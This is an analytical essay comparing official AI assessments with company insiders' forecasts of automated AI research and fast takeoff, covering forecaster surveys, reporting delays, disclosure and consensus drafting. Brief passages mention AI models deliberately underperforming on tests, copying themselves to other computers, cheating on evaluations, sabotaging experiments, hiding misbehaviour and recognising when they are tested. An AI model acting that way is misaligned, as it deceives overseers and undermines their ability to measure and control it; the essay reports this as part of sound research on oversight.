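Bengio and colleagues report that AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% that two years in the near future would contain as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters, generalists with unusually accurate forecasting records, gave 8%. Bengio and colleagues add that "forecasters' estimates increased to 18%" if AI did better than human researchers on month-long research projects.

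The last sentence is misleading about whose estimate the 18% is. In the original study, which METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, 18% is the superforecasters' median on the condition that AI could outperform human researchers. The experts' median under that condition was 20.5%, barely above the 20% they gave without it. If 18% had applied to both groups, the condition would have made the experts less confident of acceleration.

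The correct figures show what the two groups disagreed about. Once they assumed that AI could do month-long research projects better than people, their estimates almost met. This suggests that the superforecasters mainly doubted that AI would get so far in time. Suppose a typical superforecaster gives the condition a probability c, and gives acceleration a probability q if the condition is not met. Then

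0.08 = 0.18 × c + q × (1 − c)

Because q cannot be negative, c is at most 0.08 / 0.18, or about 44%. This is only a rough guide because group medians need not combine the way one person's probabilities do. But it indicates that new evidence about month-long projects should move the superforecasters much more than the experts.

The question was also more demanding than the phrase "six years in two" suggests. METR asked about effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. METR asked whether effective compute would grow, in some two-year period before 2029, by at least the same factor as it did between the start of 2018 and the start of 2024.

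Figures in the Safety Report allow an estimate of what this would take. The computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and algorithmic efficiency has improved by a factor of between two and six a year. Call the annual factor for computing power g and the one for algorithms a. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms must improve each year by a factor x, where

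g² × x² = (g × a)⁶, so x = g² × a³

With g = 5 and a = 3, algorithms would have to become 675 times as efficient every year for two years, instead of three times. That is about six times the normal pace, counted in doublings. If a is between six and two, the required pace ranges from about five to eight times normal. These growth rates do not exactly match the period from 2018 to 2024, but they show that a threefold speed-up in effective compute requires a much larger speed-up in research on algorithms.

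Both groups of forecasters thought the growth of computing power was unlikely to accelerate much. They expected that any rapid acceleration would most probably come from improvements made after a model's main training. With little acceleration likely from computing power, a forecaster could expect AI to automate a good deal of research and still give the threefold speed-up a low probability.

The study was a pilot with 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. METR chose the experts for experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress. One had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in a relevant area, and three more had done machine learning research. METR warned that they did not represent AI experts in general, and that some of the combined figures were fragile because answers differed by several orders of magnitude. With only eight experts, replacing one or two could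 have changed the median noticeably. The 20% is therefore weak evidence of what AI experts think, and it doesn't measure what company insiders think.

Forecasters disagreed much more about the consequences of acceleration than about its likelihood. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year and a greater risk of disasters on the scale of COVID. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for each event, while the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained even when forecasters assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that human-level AI had arrived and would transform energy use. The superforecasters were split on whether it implied human-level AI, and expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects. The Safety Report passage gives only the probabilities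 of acceleration, on which the two groups were relatively close.

### Faster progress on tests and AI that improves itself

The United Nations panel says fairly directly that AI's improvement on tests is speeding up. In its executive summary it describes recent progress as "rapid, and in some areas accelerating", and early in the body it writes that "empirical measurements show accelerating AI capabilities". It is more hesitant in its chapter on AI science, where it writes that improvement "has not slowed down and is potentially accelerating". AI can improve faster on tests for many reasons, including higher spending and better training methods, without doing any of the research itself.

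A chart in the same chapter supports the more direct version. An index that combines about 40 benchmarks rose 8.1 points a year until April 2024 and 15.3 points a year after that, nearly twice as fast. METR's time horizons doubled every 6.6 months before October 2024 and every 4.6 months afterwards. The word "potentially" is weaker than this evidence unless the panel doubts that tests reflect real ability. It has reason to, since it notes elsewhere that models can memorise published answers and may notice when they are being tested.

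The panel is more cautious about AI that improves itself. It writes that developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code, creating a feedback loop that "some forecasters expect will accelerate capability advances". It adds that this would make losing control of AI more likely. These statements appear in the body of the report, in a list of nine points about AI agents. The executive summary mentions AI's role in developing AI only as a useful application, alongside science, health and agriculture.

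Later, the panel sets out a sequence for AI's future without dates:

- In the short term, it expects larger models and early agents that handle real-world tasks.
- In the medium term, it expects networks of agents, AI combined with robotics, mature tools for understanding what happens inside models, and established rules for governing AI.
- In the long term, it expects "self-organizing and self-improving agents" and an "exponential acceleration of the technology".

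The panel's sequence matters more than the missing dates. It puts good tools for understanding AI, and established governance, before the point when AI starts to improve itself. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* four weeks later feared the reverse, that automated research would arrive before anyone could control its pace. A government that relied on the panel's sequence could conclude that it had time to build institutions first.

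The panel may have used "self-improving" to mean something more advanced than AI that writes most of a company's code. Placing recursive self-improvement in the future was reasonable in July 2026 under Favaro and Clark's strict definition, but "long term" still suggests a later date than Clark's forecast for 2028.

The panel gives its most precise expectations in its chapter on the economy, which cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters. The economists' median forecast for growth in US total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, was about 1.2% a year by 2030, or between 1.9% and 2.0% with rapid AI progress. Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff implies world output growing by about 19% a year, so the growth the economists expected from rapid AI progress was far below that of a takeoff. The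 panel also mentions a model of full automation in which output rises about tenfold, but gives no probability for it.

The UK AI Security Institute mostly reports what it has measured. In late 2023, the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time at software tasks that take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they succeeded more than 40% of the time. The length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete had risen from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour, doubling roughly every eight months. The institute regards eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time.

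The institute concludes from these trends that AI "widely acknowledged" as artificial general intelligence is plausible in the coming years. It says its report "should not be read as a forecast", which explains why it gives no probability. The institute tests whether AI can do simplified AI research, because success could dramatically speed up AI development. However, its chapter on losing control of AI concentrates instead on whether AI can copy itself to other computers and deliberately underperform in tests. The institute doesn't say how close it thinks automated AI research is.

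Official trend figures also leave much room for disagreement about timing. Bengio and colleagues report that AI completes half-hour software tasks 80% of the time, and that this task length doubles every seven months. The UN panel cites a doubling time of four to seven months. If the task length is half an hour at the start of 2026, doubling every seven months brings it to about 58 hours by the start of 2030, a little over a working week. Doubling every four months brings it to about 2,000 hours, or a working year. Bengio and colleagues' projection of tasks lasting several days by 2030 depends on the slower rate. Chan and colleagues use the faster recent trend and expect projects of several months by mid-2028. Most of that difference comes from which years each group used to measure the trend, and could arise even if they agreed about an intelligence explosion.

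### The American agencies' calmer view

AI has become more prominent in US intelligence assessments, but the prospect of AI progress accelerating has not. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the 2026 assessment gives AI far more prominence than the 2024 and 2025 editions did and calls it a "defining technology for the 21st century". Most of the passages Defense One describes concern familiar rivalries. The agencies write that AI has influenced targeting in recent conflicts, that China is the most capable competitor, and that other powers' progress in AI is challenging American advantages. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, likewise interprets the assessment as treating AI, quantum computing and advanced semiconductors as the main components of national power.

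Klippenstein approves of this approach. He argues in his article of 14 September that AI companies, their critics and the press all gain from exaggerated claims, and that the intelligence agencies give the most reasonable account of the dangers. He found three warnings about AI in the threat assessment: that humans must keep control of machines, that builders must reduce the risks of autonomy before wide deployment, and that AI and quantum computing will significantly affect national security. He summarises what is missing as "No human extinction, no superintelligence, no machine uprising". In his view, AI magnifies existing threats.

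His best argument is that intelligence agencies have reason to exaggerate threats, since a new danger can bring them money and authority. He acknowledges that they often do exaggerate. If even they do not warn of superintelligence, the evidence for it may be weak. He also cites other cautious institutions. The Department of Homeland Security described AI as "adding layers of complexity" to existing threats, such as disinformation, cybercrime and the spread of knowledge about weapons. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* says that AI adds chaos to problems people already face, and that this requires no superintelligence. Another RAND study found that AI might plausibly cause human extinction through engineered pathogens, geoengineering or nuclear war, but that each route faces major physical and practical obstacles.

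However, the agencies' silence is weak evidence about takeoff. The U.S. Intelligence Community says its assessment covers threats "primarily during the next year", so in March 2026 the agencies could have expected automated research in 2028 and still left it out. By November, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) had reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027 and that AI research could form a runaway loop. Most of 2027 also falls outside the year that the March assessment mainly covers.

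The assessment's subject also limits what it can show. It covers threats to the United States from foreign states, terrorist groups and other hostile actors, and AI appears mostly as something that makes those actors stronger. American companies run most of the leading effort to automate AI research, and their progress fits poorly into a document about hostile actors. The published text doesn't show whether the agencies examined a fast takeoff and thought it unlikely, or considered it outside their task.

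Klippenstein's other sources have a similar problem. The Homeland Security assessment and the *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* date from 2024, before the developments that led company staff to write their letter. He is also mainly answering claims about extinction, which is a separate question from takeoff speed. AI could improve extremely fast without killing anyone, and slowly improving AI could still help someone build a dangerous pathogen. So his case against predictions of an apocalypse may be sound and still give no reason to expect slow progress.

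A week after his article appeared, Clark described a new strategy paper in which RAND takes superintelligence much more seriously than in its older work. The paper's stated aim is to secure American advantage and "ensure humanity's survival with agency" during the transition to superintelligence. Because so much about that transition is unknown, RAND recommends a "Freedom of Action" strategy, in which the United States keeps its options open by spending money now on AI safety, ways of monitoring AI development and verifying agreements, reform of the national security institutions, and emergency plans.

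According to Clark, RAND considered seven broad strategies. They include leading the world and suppressing rivals, developing superintelligence jointly with China, relying on markets and competition, and agreeing a verifiable global halt. The most extreme is to build remote, self-sustaining settlements in case everything else fails. The best choice depends on five unknowns:

- how close AI is to becoming dangerous enough that its risks outweigh its benefits
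- whether people and advanced AI can coexist stably
- whether countries can cooperate to hold back development
- whether one country could gain a decisive lead
- whether anyone could suppress other countries' AI programmes

Takeoff speed is not a separate item, but it affects several of the items. A six-month lead matters little if progress is gradual, but it could be decisive if AI produces ten years of progress in that time. RAND treats superintelligence as something the United States should prepare for without, in Clark's account, giving a date or a probability. Preparing may be worthwhile even if superintelligence is unlikely, so the paper is not evidence that RAND expects a fast takeoff. Clark co-founded Anthropic and is not a neutral reader. He used the paper to argue that the United States is putting all its effort into speed and neglecting safety.

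### Where the gap is large and where it is small

Official assessments and insiders agree most about the present. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Safety Report both describe rapid progress, AI that helps to build AI, and tests that cannot keep up. The panel's central warning was that safeguards are falling behind what AI can do, which is close to what the employees wrote later that month. Both assessments also accept that AI could accelerate its own development. On this point, the Safety Report's "could accelerate dramatically" is no more hedged than the letter's "could be close" and "a real risk".

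Clark's 60% is three times the experts' 20% and more than seven times the superforecasters' 8%, but the forecasts are about different events. The deadlines are the same, since "before 2029" means by the end of 2028. Clark was forecasting that a model would train its own successor, which could happen as late as December 2028. The pilot study's question required two full years of very fast progress to be complete by then. If 2027 were an ordinary year by the standards of 2018 to 2024, 2028 alone would have to contain five years of progress.

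A rough calculation makes the two forecasts comparable. In the pilot study, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. The study's scenario had AI reaching such milestones by 2027, and Clark gives a 30% chance that a model will train its own successor by the end of that year. If automation on that schedule had a 50% chance of producing the acceleration, the chance of both would be 15%. The total chance of acceleration would be somewhat higher, because it could also happen without full automation or after automation in early 2028. Someone with Clark's expectations about automation could therefore give an estimate close to the experts' 20%, which would still be about twice the superforecasters' 8%. Clark has not published such a figure, and other insiders may expect a larger effect, so the calculation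 shows only that the published numbers don't prove a large disagreement.

The gap in timing is larger and easier to demonstrate. Clark forecasts that AI research will probably be fully automated by the end of 2028. The Safety Report's most dramatic scenario reaches human-level AI in 2030, and the UN panel places self-improving agents in the long term, without a date. Clark's date is perhaps two years earlier than the Safety Report's, and Clark expresses more confidence. The gap with the UN panel can't be measured, but the panel expects mature tools and established governance to come first, and Clark's dates leave little time for either. The UK and American documents add little to this comparison because one disclaims forecasting and the other looks mainly one year ahead.

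The official reports differ most from the insiders in how much prominence they give automated research. It is the entire subject of the employees' letter, but it gets only a bracketed example in the Safety Report's summary, two of nine points in the UN panel's discussion of agents, and a brief mention in the UK institute's description of its tests. This is partly because the documents have different purposes. The UN panel had to cover seven areas, from agriculture to children's rights, while the letter made a single request. This explanation is weaker for the Safety Report, which had narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI but still discussed the acceleration of research under a heading about bottlenecks.

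The criticism that official assessments understate insiders' expectations is therefore best supported on how soon automated research might arrive and how much attention it receives. It has much less support on the probability of a fast takeoff, because the assessments contain no estimate, and insiders have published none, that would allow a direct comparison.

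## How late and incomplete information affects official reports

Part of the gap may arise because official reports are based on older and less complete evidence than insiders have. That evidence usually becomes available only after a company has released a model and someone outside the company has tested it and published the results.

### From planning to publication

Bengio and his colleagues planned the 2026 Safety Report from February to July 2025, starting weeks after the first edition appeared. They used evidence published before December 2025, and several groups of outside reviewers commented on drafts. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) announced the report's release on 3 February, shortly before an AI summit in India.

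The Safety Report was published nine weeks after its evidence cut-off, which is quick for a text with over 100 contributors. But some of the evidence was already old by the cut-off. The report says the best systems succeed half the time on software tasks of "just over two hours". That matches GPT-5's time horizon, which METR published in early August 2025, so the figure was six months old when the report came out. The table shows what METR published while the report was being prepared and just afterwards.

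| Date | Stage of the Safety Report | New from METR |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August 2025 | Planning has just ended | Time horizon for GPT-5 |
| 19 November 2025 | Last days before the evidence cut-off | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
| 19 December 2025 | After the cut-off | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 29 January 2026 | Five days before release | A revised method with more long tasks |
| 3 February 2026 | Release | Gemini 3 Pro |
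| 4 February 2026 | One day after release | GPT-5.2 |
| 20 February 2026 | Seventeen days after release | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex |

Testing adds further delay. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, according to the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and METR published a time horizon for it eleven weeks later. METR says an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Its staff have to arrange access, adapt the software that lets the model use tools, run every task six times and check for runs in which the model cheated. They skip some models altogether. METR also noted in its January revision, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), that even the new set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. Someone then has to write harder tasks and pay skilled people to attempt them before anyone can measure the next models properly.

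Experiments with people take longer still. The Safety Report cites a trial in which AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex coding tasks, although they believed it was helping. The study, which METR lists as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested tools that were about a year old by the time policymakers read about them. The result may be right for those tools but a poor guide to the ones programmers were using in 2026. Such trials are among the few direct tests of whether AI speeds up technical work, which is the question that matters most for takeoff, so the evidence on that question tends to be the oldest.

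The United Nations panel worked faster, publishing on 1 July with results from spring 2026 in its charts. Comparing its figures with earlier official ones shows how quickly such numbers go out of date. In October 2025, Bengio's team put the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at about 25%, and the Safety Report still gave about 25% for GPT-5 in February. The UN panel gave 88%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions from many fields, the best score rose from about 25% in the October figures to 45% in the panel's. Most of this difference is due to real progress between the publication dates rather than slow reporting, but a government still using the older document in July would have been misinformed either way.

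### The Key Updates

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl began issuing interim reports, called Key Updates, to keep up with the field between editions. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were new when the first edition appeared in January 2025. By October, Bengio and colleagues described them as "background infrastructure" that millions of people used daily. They also noted that the year's gains had come largely without bigger training runs. A government that judged progress by the size of training runs, as many had learned to do, would have missed much of the progress made in 2025.

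The first update, published on 15 October 2025, was mainly about AI capabilities and what they imply for risk. The second, published on 25 November, covered technical safeguards and risk management. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025), a web page last revised in June 2026, still refers to only two updates, and no further one appears to have followed the February edition. The updates shortened the wait for new evidence in late 2025 but not in 2026, when Anthropic published internal figures on automated research and company employees wrote their letter.

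The UN panel has planned for the same problem by promising short thematic briefs between its main reports. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations (2026) press release.

### The arithmetic of delay

If time horizons double every T months, and a published figure rests on evidence D months old, then

current horizon = published horizon × 2^(D/T)

The UN panel's two doubling times give T values of 6.6 and 4.6 months. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that recent models have improved tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, though it predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The table shows by what factor an old figure would be too low.

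| Age of the evidence | Doubling every 6.6 months | Doubling every 4.6 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 3.5 | 6.1 | 10 |
| 18 months | 6.6 | 15 | 32 |

The first row applies to the Safety Report on the day it came out. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, so six months of growth at the UN panel's two rates would bring the best horizon to between 4.3 and 5.6 hours. The last row applies to a reader who still relies on the GPT-5 figure in February 2027, when the next edition would appear if the team keeps to the same schedule. By then the best horizon would be between 15 and 34 hours, mostly beyond the range METR thinks its tasks can measure.

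The results are sensitive to T, and estimates of T change. The UN panel's chart labels the period since October 2024 "almost 50% faster", but Epoch AI, whose analysis the panel adapted, now puts the acceleration at 40%. Using 40% would lower the factor for year-old evidence from 6.1 to 5.8. The tenfold estimate raises it to 10. Official figures give a rough check on the lower end. The Safety Report says that AI agents could reliably do half-hour coding tasks, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, which is a factor of at least three.

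Readers who try to correct for the delay need an up-to-date doubling time as well as an up-to-date starting point. For example, a reader who updates a year-old figure using the Safety Report's doubling time of seven months would multiply it by 3.3. If horizons have instead been doubling every 4.6 months, the corrected figure would still be too low by a factor of almost two.

### Late about ability, but not necessarily wrong about takeoff

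If AI capabilities grow exponentially, a report that is always late by the same amount will understate what AI can do now but still give the right growth rate. For example, if horizons keep doubling every 4.6 months, a report that is always a year late will always give a horizon about one-sixth of the current one.

A forecast of takeoff speed depends mostly on things other than current ability, such as how quickly ideas become harder to find and whether people still have to do some of the work. A longer time horizon is only weak evidence about any of these. A sceptic could accept the newest figures and still expect the last fifth of research work to take years more to automate. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion could have held that view in 2023, when horizons were only minutes long. The factors in the table therefore measure how far a report is behind on current ability, and critics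 who cite them as proof that it underestimates fast takeoff need a further argument.

Delay causes a more serious problem when the growth rate itself changes. If the doubling time falls from 6.6 to 4.6 months, horizons are only about 30% longer than they would have been after half a year, and about 70% longer after a full year. Individual measurements are too imprecise to confirm a 30% difference. The UN panel dates the change to October 2024 but reported it in July 2026, 21 months later. Sixteen months after the change, the Safety Report still used a doubling time of seven months.

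Late evidence does not fully explain the seven-month doubling time. In the October 2025 update, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl had already reported that horizons rose from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August, a doubling about every four months. According to the LessWrong post, METR had also mentioned a possible speed-up when it first published the measure. Seven months was the average over six years, and preferring it to a few months of rapid growth was defensible. But the authors had the newer numbers, so they chose the longer average more out of caution than because information arrived late.

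In a fast takeoff, delay would matter far more than it does now. In the intelligence explosion that Chan, Winter and colleagues model, software quality first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling is shorter. If every doubling took 4.5 months, year-old evidence would understate software quality about sixfold. Seventeen months into the modelled explosion, year-old evidence would understate it about 180-fold, because quality would have doubled seven and a half times in the previous year. Cutting the time between evidence and publication from nine weeks to six would hardly help. Governments would need a way to monitor companies continuously, which would depend on what the companies let them see.

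### What companies choose to share

The UN panel describes an "information asymmetry" between AI companies and everyone else. The companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems. The law requires some disclosures, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers decide to share. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, where independent bodies check safety against common standards.

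The problem is especially serious for automated research, because the most relevant activity takes place before a product exists. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on the subject in July 2025 and published its findings in January 2026 in *When AI Builds AI*. The participants agreed that companies already use AI to speed up their research and often use new models internally before releasing them. Outsiders rely almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information" to learn about this. CSET called automated research a potential source of "major strategic surprise" and recommended preparing now, while acknowledging that experts disagree about how likely the extreme scenarios are.

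The workshop also concluded that more data may not settle the disagreement. Participants who expected acceleration and those who expected a plateau had different assumptions about how AI research works, and both sets of assumptions could fit the same new evidence. In an invented example, one expert expects an intelligence explosion and gives a 95% chance that AI will write more of a company's code next year. Another expects a plateau but still gives an 85% chance, because they never thought coding was the hard part. If it happens, an observer who initially found the two experts equally credible should raise their confidence in the explosion view only from 50% to about 53%. CSET warned that it may therefore be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion in advance, or to rule one out.

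This weakens the argument that official reports would match insiders' views if the report writers had the same information. The two groups would probably agree more about what AI can do now. But the same disagreements about takeoff could remain, as they do among the company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed.

Missing information can also make a report overstate the pace of change. In June 2026, Anthropic released internal data on how much Claude speeds up its own development. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* described this as the company's first such disclosure. The data came out too late for the Safety Report to use and less than four weeks before the UN panel's deadline. But a report that relied on such figures might just as easily overstate the effect, since companies have good reason to publish impressive numbers and keep disappointing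 ones private.

Companies also had a chance to comment on the Safety Report before it came out, and its list of industry reviewers includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their staff could have objected to passages they thought were out of date, but they didn't have to reveal unpublished results.

### What outsiders find when companies let them in

Some independent evaluators have seen much more than the published evidence. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information such as how those companies use the models internally, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). That is far more access than the UN panel describes for government experts.

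METR's work also shows that a company's internal evidence can be limited. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research because the model could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous ability, so those tests could no longer settle whether it could replace these researchers. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

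METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's report on 8 May, about three months after the report came out, and judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could do all of the research itself. Also on 8 May, METR added a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, to its list of time horizons.

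A later study came closer to measuring acceleration directly. Between August and October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, test results for unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up, which would mean that AI alone made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast if the contributions multiply, or 1.8 times if they add.

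No official assessment from the first half of 2026 contains a comparable estimate. METR's study suggests that evaluators can supply part of the missing evidence if a company cooperates. But even with unusual access, the plausible range was wide, from 1.3 to three times the earlier pace of progress. The study also covers only one company and well-specified tasks, the kind AI does best.

### Fourteen things to measure

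*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators that would make the effect of automation easier to track. Five come from experiments, such as tests of AI on research tasks and comparisons between people, AI systems and mixed teams. Two come from staff surveys, three from records of daily work, and four from company-wide figures such as spending. Several concern oversight, including how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour. The table lists the indicators most useful for judging whether a takeoff is under way.

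| Indicator | Possible sign of automation or faster progress | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given performance | Large gains that continue | Companies, or researchers using existing data |
| Division of computing power between research activities | More of it goes to running AI inside the company | Governments in confidence; outsiders from public sources |
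| Computing costs as a share of research spending | The share rises | Governments in confidence |
| Number of AI researchers | The number falls | Companies; outsiders from public sources |
| How researchers spend their time | Less time on work that AI can do | Companies, with time-tracking software |
| AI's part in major decisions | AI helps to choose research priorities or training runs | Staff surveys; governments in confidence |

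Only the first of these indicators measures progress itself, while the others measure how much work AI is doing and can change for other reasons. Computing may take a larger share of spending because chips have become more expensive. The number of researchers may rise because the company is growing, even if AI does most of the work. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using the indicators together. If computing costs rose relative to wages, researchers spent less time on experiments, and algorithms became more efficient at an increasing rate, it would be hard to explain all three without AI speeding up research.

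They also considered how willing companies would be to share each figure. Companies will probably publish strong test results for marketing and recruitment and may leave out weak ones. Comparisons between people and AI are harder to share, because either result can embarrass a company. If teams of people and AI do much better than AI alone, the company's claims about its agents look exaggerated. If AI does better alone, the public may worry about unemployment or an uncontrollable intelligence explosion.

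Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps with figures combined across the industry. This would help governments more than it would help readers of official reports. An international panel could cite an industry-wide average if a government released it, but not a single company's confidential figures. An average could also hide one company pulling ahead of the others, which matters to anyone interested in takeoff.

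### What governments may know but not publish

Official publications may also omit some of what governments know. In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to create a framework for reviewing the most advanced AI models. Companies can volunteer a model for a government review of its cyber capabilities, lasting up to 30 days before release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation*. Officials presented the finished framework to companies at a closed meeting on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not intend to publish the framework and would give the details only to participating companies.

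The order itself keeps some information secret. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) noted that the public would also not learn which "trusted partners" get early access. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the order classifies the tests of cyber ability and the threshold for coverage, but not the whole framework. The White House chose to keep the rest private, and an official there told Axios that unclassified information was not necessarily something "we are going to broadcast".

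Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework applied to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define "state of the art". It initially left out open models, whose weights anyone can download. According to the Center for AI Safety, WIRED reported about a week later that the White House planned to include open models once they reached the same level.

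The framework is a procedure for testing models, so keeping it private does not show that officials have reached a secret conclusion about takeoff. It does mean that a US agency could learn a good deal about unreleased models without any of it appearing in a public assessment. The people who write the international reports would not learn it either. The 2026 Safety Report also does not list the United States among the countries on its advisory panel, although most of the leading companies are American.

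What the agencies learn may have limited value for judging takeoff. A month-long cyber review can establish whether a model finds security flaws, but it may not reveal how much the model speeds up its developer's research. By the time a company submits a model, its own researchers may already have been using it. The British government testing that has become public has had a similar emphasis. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that the UK AI Security Institute rated GPT-5.5 the best model on individual cyber tasks, and that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. Sustained work like this requires skills that are also useful in AI research, so officials can draw some inferences from it. But to estimate how fast AI is improving itself, they would still need information on spending, staffing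 and computing use.

Secrecy makes it unclear what officials have learned from testing unreleased models. They might privately be closer to the insiders' views than their published assessments suggest, or they might have found that the models do less than the companies claim. Senate Democrats called for a detailed public framework on 3 August, and two days later the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, announced a freedom-of-information request for the text shown to companies. Even if the request succeeds, the document will reveal only how the government plans to test models, not the results, which will remain with the agencies and companies that have seen them.

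## How consensus drafting and institutional caution affect official reports

Even with better access to company data, an official report's authors would still have to agree on its wording. Whether consensus drafting removes the most alarming possibilities, as critics suspect, depends on who has to agree, and procedures vary more than the critics suggest.

### Who can change the wording

A team of more than 30 independent writers, led by Bengio, drafts the Safety Report. Outside specialists read the early drafts. The writers then send a consolidated draft to experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, to two dozen senior advisers, and to representatives of companies and civil society. The nominated experts may give only technical feedback. The writers incorporate comments "where appropriate" and have full discretion over the content, and Bengio has ultimate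 responsibility for it.

A government that dislikes a passage on automated research can ask for a change but cannot insist on one, though it may still have some influence. The UK AI Security Institute helps to staff the secretariat, and British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition. Writers who want governments to use their work also have a reason to avoid wording that those governments' nominees would dislike. An outsider would need to compare successive drafts with the reviewers' comments to see how often this happens.

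The UN panel's forty members serve in a personal capacity and have full discretion over their text. They describe it as a "broad consensus", which could mean 25 members or 38, and no member has to endorse every point. The panel's UN mandate includes documenting disagreements as well as consensus, so a member who expects a fast takeoff does not have to persuade the other 39 for the report to mention that view.

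Governments have much more control over the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research. Delegates go through each Summary for Policymakers line by line until no government objects. The scientists attend and can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying chapters, which governments accept without editing in this way. In Berlin in April 2014, delegates removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, a sensitive subject in climate negotiations.

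| Report | Who writes it | Who can insist on a change |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC summaries | Scientists | Any government, within the limits of the underlying chapters |
| Bengio and colleagues' Safety Report | Independent writers | The writing team and Bengio |
| United Nations panel's report | Forty members in a personal capacity | The members |
| UK AI Security Institute reports and the US threat assessment | Government staff | Their superiors in government |

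Among AI reports, direct government pressure is most likely in the last row, because the authors work for the governments that publish the text. Ministers can also change what a government body studies. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This shows how a government can affect a report before anyone drafts it, though it doesn't show that anyone removed a passage about takeoff.

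The accusation that governments water down the text does not fit the two international reports well. If the reports are too cautious about takeoff, the more likely causes are how the writers combine their opinions, what evidence they admit, and the habits they bring from academic work.

### What ten people can agree on

Combining opinions can change how a group reports a tail risk, meaning a severe outcome that most members consider unlikely, even if everyone is honest and nobody applies pressure. Suppose the ten members of a panel put the probability of a fast takeoff at 1%, 2%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 70%. The median is 7.5% and the mean is 17.5%. The table shows how many members could sign various sentences without contradicting their own estimates.

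| Sentence | Members who could sign |
|---|---|
| A fast takeoff is possible | 10 |
| The probability is at least 2% | 9 |
| The probability is at least 5% | 7 |
| The probability is at least 10% | 5 |
| The probability is at least 50% | 2 |
| The probability is no more than 10% | 7 |

If all ten panel members must agree, the only useful statement they can make is that a fast takeoff is possible. They could also agree that its probability is between 1% and 70%, but that is hardly more helpful. If seven members are enough, the panel can publish a range of 5% to 10%. Seven members support each bound, but only four have estimates inside the range, because three have estimates below it and the other three above it.

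The two most worried members affect the mean much more than the median. Without their estimates, the mean of the remaining eight would be 6.9% instead of 17.5%. If the most worried member moved from 70% to 99%, the mean would rise to 20.4% and the median would stay at 7.5%. Suppose a precaution is worth taking at any probability above 10%. A government would take it if it relied on the panel's mean, but not if it relied on the median.

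Neither figure is automatically the right one. If each member is equally likely to have the correct estimate, the probability a government should use is the mean:

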